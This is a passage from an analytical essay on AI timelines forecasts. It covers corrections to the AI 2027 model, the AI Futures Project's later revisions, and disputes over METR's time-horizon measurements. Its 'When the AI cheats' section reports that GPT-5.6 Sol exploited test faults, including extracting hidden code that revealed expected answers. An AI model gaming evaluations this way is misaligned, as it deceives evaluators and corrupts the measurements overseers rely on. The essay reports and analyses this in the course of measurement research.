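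A graph on the AI 2027 website showed METR's data with a rising curve on which, according to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last. The model used 10%. Lifland had drawn the curve as an illustration, separately from the timelines model, but Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, called a version of it AI 2027's prediction and noted that OpenAI's newest models fell on it. The modellers later discovered that, because of a bug in the drawing code, the curve didn't match its own caption either.

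The AI 2027 forecasters apologised and added that their model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 was lower in 2025 than the curve they had plotted. If they had plotted the real model, they said, new results would have looked like stronger support for short timelines. That may well be true, but readers who wanted to check the forecast against new results had the wrong curve.

### How far the forecast moved

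Lifland made most of the corrections in May 2025, before titotal's post appeared, and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all of them. He estimated the effect of each by running 5,000 simulations.

| Change in May 2025 | Time horizon extension, months | Benchmarks and gaps, months |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort | +13 | +8 |
| Superexponential growth may start later | +5 | −1 |
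| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | +3 | +2 |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of the growth in researchers | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of the growth in compute | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about α | +1 | +1 |
| **All changes together** | **+18** | **+15** |

The separate effects don't add up exactly because simulations vary from run to run and the changes interact. The largest effect came from revising how AI labour speeds up research in the model, a change unrelated to the disputed curve. Lifland had not properly allowed for ideas getting harder to find, so he adopted Davidson's assumption that each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress.

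Lifland also changed when superexponential growth begins. In the new version, it starts immediately in 25% of runs, and the chance that it has started rises with the time horizon. titotal saw no reason for a delayed start and objected that about 90% of runs now eventually became superexponential. Lifland replied that the argument from skills is much stronger for long tasks. The new version fits his intuitions better than the April version did, but it has more numbers that nobody can check.

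The May revision moved the median for time horizon extension by 18 months, from August 2027 to February 2029. Fixing the bug from titotal's audit moved it another nine months, to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland also found a mistake in his reasoning about the cost and speed gap. He had estimated that the gap would take 6.9 months to close, but the trends he had used implied 0.7 to 1.9 years.

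The remaining probability of an early date still depends a good deal on the curve. Lifland said that somebody who was very confident there was no superexponential growth, apart from the effect of AI research help, should put the chance by the end of 2027 much lower, though still above 10%. (The project has since replaced the model, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) it put real progress at about 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027.)

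titotal and the modellers never agreed on whether a model with these faults should have been published. titotal had no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise, but objected to attaching one to a compelling story and presenting it as rigorous research, because people were making life decisions based on it. The modellers replied that people have to make such decisions anyway. Someone who is choosing whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AGI will arrive, and they think intuition combined with a model beats intuition alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, added that posting a wrong answer at length is how one gets criticism as good as titotal's. Against this, a commenter on titotal's post recalled *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that people cited in favour of austerity before critics found an error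 in its spreadsheet. The nine-month bug is a strong argument for publishing the code, but it is no defence of the presentation, and the modellers didn't add a prominent warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" until December 2025.

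## Revising forecasts as evidence arrives: the AI Futures Project, 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project corrected its AI 2027 timelines model several times in 2025 and replaced it in December. The announcement, *AI Futures Model* (2025), also changed the main milestone from the superhuman coder to the automated coder. An automated coder can replace an AI company's whole coding staff, getting as much done alone with 5% of the company's compute as the human coders would without AI. A superhuman coder also has to be far faster and more numerous than the company's engineers, so it should arrive later. With Lifland's inputs, the new model's median was late 2030 for the automated coder and about 2032 for the superhuman coder.

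### How the new model works

The model first estimates how much effective compute an automated coder needs. To do this, the modellers choose the time horizon they think such a coder would have and extend METR's trend to that length. The model then calculates when the leading company will have that much effective compute, based on the growth of its chips and staff and on how much AI helps with research.

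In the April 2025 model, software progress depended only on labour. In the new one, researchers also need compute for experiments, so adding AI coders helps less and less as the coders compete for the same chips. The modellers also added "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. An AI that automates coding and matches the best human researcher in taste can fully automate AI research. The model then follows progress to AGI and superintelligence. When the project reports its medians for AGI, it means AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

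The speed of this last stage depends on whether each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes less time than the one before. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, if only taste improved, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, because ideas would become harder to find faster than taste improved. Doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations. The modellers had little direct evidence of how quickly taste improves, so they estimated it from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. Kokotajlo said he trusted the model less for takeoff than for timelines.

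### The difficulty of each doubling

The new model still allows for superexponential growth in the time horizon. An input called the doubling difficulty growth factor sets how much progress each doubling requires relative to the one before. With steady progress, a factor of 1 produces exponential growth, while a factor below 1 makes growth superexponential because each doubling requires less progress than the last.

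For example, an AI with a two-hour horizon needs about ten doublings to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months, all ten take 55 months with a factor of 1, 36 months with a factor of 0.9, and 88 months with a factor of 1.1. The full model can magnify these differences because the modellers expect compute and staff to grow more slowly in later years, so a forecast that has already slipped tends to slip further.

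Thomas Kwa, who had earlier summarized the model, reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this factor alone can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo had tried a smaller change in December. When he assumed exponential growth and kept his other inputs the same, the model predicted the automated coder in 2034, five years later than before. When he also assumed the doubling time of about four months seen in recent AI models, it predicted 2030. He preferred superexponential growth for the theoretical reasons that titotal had disputed, and he was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend.

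### Where the five years came from

The new model's median for the superhuman coder was about five years later than that of the AI 2027 time horizon method. The modellers attributed about two of those years to a smaller research speed-up before coding was fully automated. They now allowed for diminishing returns to research, and intermediate AI systems helped less than in the old model, partly because of the bug that titotal's audit had exposed. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, and the need for experiment compute added another. The remaining year came from changes to other inputs, including 0.6 years because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old model predicted.

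This comparison starts from the uncorrected model of April 2025. Corrections in mid-2025 had already moved the time horizon median more than two years later, a little under half of the five-year difference. Part of the apparent effect of the new model in December is therefore due to earlier criticism.

### METR's simpler model

Kwa's main complaint was that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to understand and more likely to overfit. His own has eight and does not use time horizons at all. It has two equations:

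S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1/(1 + (E/(C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is the speed at which it improves. L is human research labour. C is compute, so C × S is effective compute. f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. As in Davidson's model, human researchers concentrate on the rest, which is why the equation divides L by 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how much harder improvements become as software gets better.

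In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how fast automation rises after that. Kwa assumed that going from 50% to 73% of the tasks takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. He also assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026. He assumed software efficiency was then growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold.

With values in the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI starts at 37.5% and needs about two million times as much effective compute to reach 99%. If effective compute grows at a steady 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7 years, until about September 2031. In his simulations, AI speeds up research, but compute and staff grow more slowly after 2029, and the median year for reaching 99% is 2032.

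He assumes that time horizons don't grow superexponentially, that AI never automates the last few tasks, and that plentiful AI labour can't make up for scarce human labour. These assumptions make the forecast later. He also assumes that more compute can always replace researchers, without the limit that the AI Futures Project imposes. This makes the forecast earlier, but he thought it made little difference over the period he modelled. The forecast depended most on the inputs β and v.

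Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model's results hold up fairly well when the model is simplified. His median is close to Lifland's, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because Kwa was forecasting the automation of 99% of AI research, a harder milestone than automating coding. He also took his inputs from educated guesses in other timelines models and from asking around, so his model is not a fully independent check. He couldn't test the model against past data because AI had automated very little research before 2025. He spent about 15 hours on the project and put little weight on the exact date.

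Kwa's objection to time horizons is stronger. He argued that directly estimating uplift, or how much AI speeds up people's work, would produce much narrower forecasts. One reply was that there was too little evidence about current uplift or its trend to expect more than a slight improvement. Kokotajlo had said in December that uplift would be a much better trend to extend if the data existed. Six months after Kwa's note, the project made uplift its preferred method.

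### The medians since April 2025

The table gives the two forecasters' own medians, which adjust the models' results for things the models leave out. Most of the AGI history is in the AI Futures Project's January 2026 post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | AI 2027 model, with Lifland allowing for mistakes in it |
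| Automated coder | December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 | New model |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster METR trend, and a shorter required horizon for Kokotajlo |
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | As for the superhuman coder |
| AGI | July 2025 | | 2033 | Corrections to the AI 2027 model, and METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down |
| AGI | August 2025 | end of 2029 | | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
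| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in AI 2027 for Kokotajlo, early results of the new model for Lifland |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | New model |
| AGI | April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | As for the automated coder |
| AGI | August 2026 | November 2028 | | Uplift and revenue methods |

The AGI dates for April 2026 are approximate because the AI Futures Project said only that they had moved earlier by about a year and a half. The August date comes from a comment on the project's blog, in which a reader quoted the project's forecast page. By 2 October 2026, the project had listed no later timelines update.

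Newspapers made the shift in late 2025 look larger than it was. Several compared 2027, previously the forecasters' single most likely year, with the new model's median. Some also mistook the date on the model's website, which came from Lifland's later inputs, for Kokotajlo's view. The project changed the default display and published its old medians, which it admitted had not been prominent.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why the forecasts moved in April. In it, Lifland starts from early 2032, slightly earlier than his December figure. METR had released a new version of its measurements, in which time horizons grew faster, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had stayed on the fast trend seen since 2024. Both forecasters had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now chose four months and Lifland 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo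 enough that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

Under exponential growth, Kokotajlo's shorter requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. The faster doubling time removes 15 months over ten doublings, so the new METR data probably mattered more than his changed judgement about the requirement. Lifland's forecast is consistent with this. The post mentions no change to his requirement, yet his median moved by at least as much as Kokotajlo's.

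### Uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the project added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, because it was unclear what time horizon one would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains the first with a calculation based on uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies programmers' speed. The gain is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date of about May 2028. In the full model, growth speeds up as AI approaches complete automation. Its median for Kokotajlo with this method alone was October 2027, according to the same reader.

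This method is less sensitive to a single uncertain number than the time horizon method is. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. Starting there moves the simple forecast to spring 2030. Lengthening the doubling time from five months to ten gives early 2030, and making both changes gives early 2034. These shifts are large, but the range is much narrower than the one Kwa found for time horizons.

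The doubling time is still hard to measure. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every two months. The modellers lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the model in the second survey, Mythos Preview, was ahead of the company's long-term trend. They argued that the growth rate is right even if staff exaggerate, as long as they do so by the same factor each time. But the first figure was a median for heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean, so part of the increase may come from comparing different groups and different averages. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months leaves some room for error because he partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the gain was growing more slowly.

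A reader also questioned whether uplift can show when a company could do without programmers. If AI can't do some part of a programmer's job, the company still needs the programmer, however much faster AI makes them. The reply was that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so uplift indicates how much remains. This is reasonable if the remaining tasks are similar. If the last few need an ability that AI lacks, uplift could keep rising for years without producing an automated coder.

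The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. That implied roughly tenfold growth a year, but the modellers expected growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold. Readers objected that a company can sell more AI without making it more capable, and that competition can hold revenue down while capabilities rise. The modellers acknowledged that revenue depends on things other than capabilities and gave most weight to uplift.

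All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because he had guessed the inputs before seeing the results. But Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift calculation before choosing his uplift inputs, and the modellers said they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The methods also share a forecast of how fast effective compute will grow, so if that forecast is wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction.

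### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026 the project also graded the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 by calculating how fast each quantity had changed relative to the scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The project judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

That result depends on how one averages the scores. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and the project thought that counting each one equally would give compute too much influence. This is a sensible reason to average by category.

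Uplift scored especially badly, which surprised a reader who had seen AI coding improve quickly in late 2025. The project replied that it had overestimated uplift when it published the scenario. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, so the real improvement during the year added almost nothing to the score. The project conceded that this was arguably unfair to the scenario.

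Another reader thought the qualitative grading was too generous. A graph from the project implied that Agent-1, the scenario's AI from late 2025, should have an 80% time horizon of a week to a month. No real AI had one that long, yet the project counted most of the predictions about Agent-1 as correct. The project also admitted that it had not mentioned how quickly companies now release their best models, whereas in the scenario they use Agent-1 internally for longer.

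In August the project put the pace at 70% to 90%, with 75% as its main figure. It had dropped some of the older predictions about benchmarks and compute, and had begun to score uplift inside companies separately from uplift for the public, so the rise from 65% is not clean evidence that progress sped up. The largest error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI. In a forum discussion, a project member relayed a point from Twitter that public awareness has no effect on how fast AI improves, and accepted that the project perhaps should have left this category out, which would have made the pace look faster. The scenario was also less accurate about mid-2026 than about early 2026, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects as predicted.

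Dividing the scenario's time to an event by the observed pace gives a revised date. An event that the scenario places 20 months after its publication in April 2025 would come in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo used these dates as a further check on his forecast for the automated coder, which he moved to one month earlier than the model's result. This method assumes that actual progress will stay behind the scenario by the same proportion even as the scenario accelerates, although the scenario's early part is easier to predict than the part where AI does most of the research.

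### Moving later, then earlier

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved about two and a half years later, and by August it had moved about two years earlier again. An obvious criticism is that no stable method produces these dates. The project responds that forecasts should change with the evidence, and that it had told readers to expect changes in both directions.

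In December 2025, Kokotajlo listed developments that would change his mind, including time horizons continuing to grow at their current pace or faster. He thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. The fast growth continued, and in April 2026 he moved his forecast earlier, as he had said he would. But his list did not specify how far he would move it, and it included no rule that seeing one impressive model would justify cutting the required horizon to one year.

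The charge has more force against the move in 2025. The modellers said that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had. They were right to fix the errors, but if better equations can move a forecast by years, it was less certain than the original equations implied. Lifland's personal median for the superhuman coder had been later than the result of either AI 2027 method because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes, and he made a similar allowance with the new model. Outsiders can inspect the code, but they can't check this kind of adjustment or the private information that Kokotajlo said in December was pushing him towards earlier dates.

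In August the project changed its method again, but its forecast dates hardly moved, which is a better sign. However, it also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, whereas its earlier notes had implied that they allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns. The forecast will therefore be difficult to score if there is a deliberate pause and 2028 passes without an automated coder.

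More data may not narrow the forecasts. When a reader asked whether a year of new evidence should reduce the uncertainty, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but could easily increase it. If progress is slower than expected, the remaining probability spreads over later years, when compute is growing more slowly. The two forecasters' medians have also stayed about the same number of years apart. When a reader of the August update pointed this out, Lifland agreed that it was somewhat concerning.

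## Re-analysing the data behind the time horizon trend

AI 2027 and the AI Futures Project's later forecasts relied partly on METR's trend. Extending the trend requires two numbers, the current time horizon (the level) and the doubling time (the slope). An error in the level usually shifts a forecast by months, while an error in the slope can shift it by years.

### From task results to a horizon

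METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its results, defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

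Each AI then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR assumes that the success rate falls smoothly as the task length t increases:

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

A computer finds the values of h and β that best explain the AI's results. The 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. A larger β means that success falls more steeply. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same two values:

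horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, initially had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the logistic curve's slope β is ln 4 divided by ln(289/27), or about 0.58. This shallow curve implies success on 96% of one-minute tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 22% of 40-hour tasks.

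These percentages are averages over tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but it solved about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours on every attempt, never solved another third, and solved the rest only some of the time.

To calculate a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date for AIs that led the field when they came out, and fits a straight line. For example, in METR's January 2026 figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one about every 113 days. The full fit uses all the points, so it depends less on any one pair. METR used this method to get the seven-month doubling time in its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

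### Fourteen tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks, but only 14 took people between one and four hours, the range that the leading AIs passed through in 2025. One critic thought 14 tasks were far too few to support the conclusions people were drawing about AI timelines. The task topics were also public, so a company could raise its score, even unintentionally, by training on similar problems.

The critic's example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved roughly 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours. METR still gave it a horizon of only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks that took two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, and these failures lowered the whole curve.

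The critic also suspected that the exponential trend came from the logistic curve itself. With β fixed at 0.7, each AI's overall accuracy was enough to reproduce the trend, regardless of which tasks it had solved. A METR researcher answered that many other curves, even a crude straight line, give the same trend. This supports the critic's view that a horizon contains little information beyond accuracy. But exponential growth still isn't automatic, because a new AI fits the trend only if it is released at the right time.

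Another doubt was whether task length predicts difficulty at all for tasks longer than a minute. A reader re-ran METR's analysis without the shortest tasks. Average success still fell by 7.6 percentage points for each doubling of length, compared with 7.2 in the original. But length explained only 51% of the variation between tasks, down from 83%.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading AIs passed through the flat range in 2023 and 2024, so a doubling time measured from those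 years onward may partly reflect an easy stretch of the scale.

Other critics objected to the width of METR's confidence intervals. To calculate an interval, METR repeatedly draws a random sample of its tasks and attempts and refits the curve. For Opus 4.5, this initially gave a range from under two hours to about 21 hours. The critics noted that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap heavily, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better.

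A METR researcher replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all AIs together. If the suite contains unusually easy long tasks, two AIs being compared will both get horizons that are too long, but the better one will still score higher. METR can therefore rank AIs more reliably than their overlapping confidence intervals suggest. The error in each AI's horizon remains, so this doesn't help a forecaster who needs to know how far the best AI is from a fixed threshold.

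### Whether the data can show acceleration

The AI 2027 modellers justified their superexponential curve mostly by argument because the data could not show whether the trend was superexponential. A later re-analysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reached the same conclusion with a better statistical method. It used item response theory, which comes from educational testing and estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the re-analysis, the students are AIs and the questions are METR's tasks. METR's own model does not explicitly represent differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length.

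The author then assumed four different shapes for the growth of ability over time. All four fitted the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differ by years. The table gives the average date at which an AI's 50% horizon reaches each length. The author included 125 years because the AI Futures Project's automated coder might need a horizon that long.

| Growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
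|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, with steady acceleration | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

METR states on its results page that an exponential fits much better than the alternatives it tried. This is compatible with the re-analysis, because METR tried linear growth and a hyperbola, which are both very different from an exponential, while the re-analysis tested milder departures. Thomas Kwa of METR expected that data going back to 2019 would favour the exponential or something slightly faster. When the author added those data, the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

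The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, as the AI 2027 curve does. The estimated date stayed close to the author's starting assumption, so METR's data contain almost no information about the date.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

The re-analysis also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. An 80% horizon could refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a task picked at random. The horizon for a random task is shorter, because an unusually easy task can raise the success rate only from 80% to 100%, while an unusually hard one can lower it almost to zero. METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the author calculated 21 minutes for an average task and 0.8 minutes for a random one.

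In the re-analysis, this moves the dates for a one-month horizon by 11 to 20 months, with the largest shift under exponential growth. A drop from 21 minutes to 0.8 minutes is 4.7 doublings, which take about 20 months to recover at the estimated 4.3 months each. The author thought the effect on timelines was small, no more than about a year, because this lowers every horizon without changing the slope.

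Kwa, of METR, disputed the claim, pointing out that METR fits its curve to results from all tasks, easy and hard, so its 80% horizon is closer to the random version. The author conceded that the description of METR's method was wrong, but doubted that the method matched either definition.

Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model that also used the random version. It gave recent AIs 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that his results differed from the re-analysis because of tasks whose length METR had only estimated. The re-analysis treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which lowers the 80% horizon, whereas Barry used only tasks that people had completed. His explanation is plausible, and the tenfold claim looks weak when one similar model gives longer horizons than METR's and the other gives shorter ones.

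### Time Horizon 1.1 changes the slope

METR itself made the largest revision to the trend. In January 2026, it released Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. The update also changed 53 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31.

The table shows the old and new doubling times, and its last two columns are calculated from the new ones. Twelve hours is roughly the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the following month.

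| Trend since | Old doubling time, days | New doubling time, days | Growth per year at the new rate | Time from 12 hours to a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 197 | 3.6-fold | 4.0 years |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9-fold | 2.6 years |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold | 1.8 years |

The estimated growth in time horizons since 2023 became about a quarter faster, mainly because METR's test had changed. This raised the estimates for newer AIs and lowered those for older ones. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR changed its testing software at the same time, but found that this had little effect. It concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

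The trend since 2019 barely changed in METR's new fit, but this is weak evidence that the trend is robust, because METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

The choice of starting year matters more than the revision does, and can more than halve the projected time to a working-year horizon. Statistics alone can't settle which year to use, because that depends on whether AI companies did something around 2024 that will continue to work. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that welcomed the new figures as tenfold growth a year, expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning would by then account for a sizeable share of spending on compute, and companies could no longer speed up progress by shifting money into it. The post also noted that METR's first hint of a faster trend since 2024 had come from only six data points.

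### The March correction changes the level

METR's other revision fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had included a penalty on β². Such penalties, known as regularisation, are commonly used to stop a model from fitting noise too closely, but this one made every curve too shallow. For the strongest AIs, the shallow curves crossed 50% too far to the right, so their 50% horizons were too long, while their 80% horizons were too short.

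According to a March 2026 note by METR, removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which over the three years from early 2023 would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days by about five days. The writer Dror Poleg has since cited doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023 from METR's results file, which includes AIs released up to April 2026. The correction therefore changed the estimated horizons much more than their growth rate, though the newer AIs in the file also affect the fitted trend.

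The same note examined how other reasonable choices would change the results, mostly using Opus 4.6. In one test, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve had to be shallow to fit a few failures on very easy tasks, and since no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, little else constrained it at long task lengths. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

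The human times are noisy too. METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than METR thinks, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. To measure the effect, METR added more noise to the data, recorded how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons without noise.

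| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The drop on private tasks could suggest that Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 on the public ones. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the research engineering tasks responsible for most of the difference. METR thought it more likely that a few tasks happened to suit the model.

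The lowest figure in the table is 1.2 doublings below METR's. If every AI's horizon were too long by that factor, correcting them would move a forecast about five months later, at 131 days per doubling. But METR found that noise had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so the correction would also flatten the recent slope somewhat. METR considers this less important than the choice of tasks, which can change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

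### A forecast that was too cautious

Most of these criticisms imply that METR's figures exaggerate what AI can do, but Cotra underestimated AI progress when she used them. In January 2026 she forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Extending the long-run trend from Opus 4.5's five hours gave a little under 20 hours, which she raised to 24 because progress might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

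METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 followed in February. In early March, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by December. Cotra had joined METR by March and didn't take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She gave more weight to the results on long tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours.

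Her January median implied a doubling about every five months. If she had used the 131-day doubling time that METR published two weeks later, she would have forecast about 32 hours, still within her range. With 89 days, she would have forecast nearly 80. Most of her revision therefore comes from switching from the long-run slope to the most recent one. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, was more cautious about the same result and thought the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR had warned that METR meant it literally when it called its measurements extremely noisy.

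Cotra also had a theoretical reason to expect faster growth. Several people can split up a month-long project more easily than a one-hour debugging job. If long projects mostly consist of shorter ones, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size. The time horizon would then grow faster than exponentially from about this point. She didn't expect this to work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well could itself take two months. Her argument gives the AI 2027 modellers some support, because it offers a specific reason for growth to speed up once AIs can do tasks that take weeks.

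METR's task suite can't show whether her January forecast was wrong. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described the suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. As The Decoder reported, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long.

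### When the AI cheats

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not produce a usable time horizon. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

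METR normally counts such attempts as failures. R&D World reported the results of that rule and two alternatives:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

METR can count an attempt in which the AI cheated as a failure, count it as a success, or discard it, but none of these rules measures whether the AI could have done the work honestly, which is what forecasters want to know. Counting the attempt as a failure underestimates an AI that could have solved the task without cheating. If METR counts it as a success, the time horizon partly measures skill at breaking tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding such attempts, which seems fairer, also removes data from some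 of the most informative tasks.

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that gap equals 20 months of progress, four times the shift from the lowest adjusted figure for Opus 4.6. METR considered none of the three numbers robust, but thought the AI was not far ahead of its rivals. Human reviewers also have to decide which attempts count as cheating, so the horizon of a model that often cheats depends partly on how many cases the reviewers catch.

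### Measurements since September 2026

METR has since relied less on the old suite. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

In November METR published a study of progress at Anthropic, based on company data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate came from an index of many benchmarks, so it is evidence of a recent acceleration that doesn't depend on METR's few long tasks. But the index covers work that is easy to check. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't verify much of the study.

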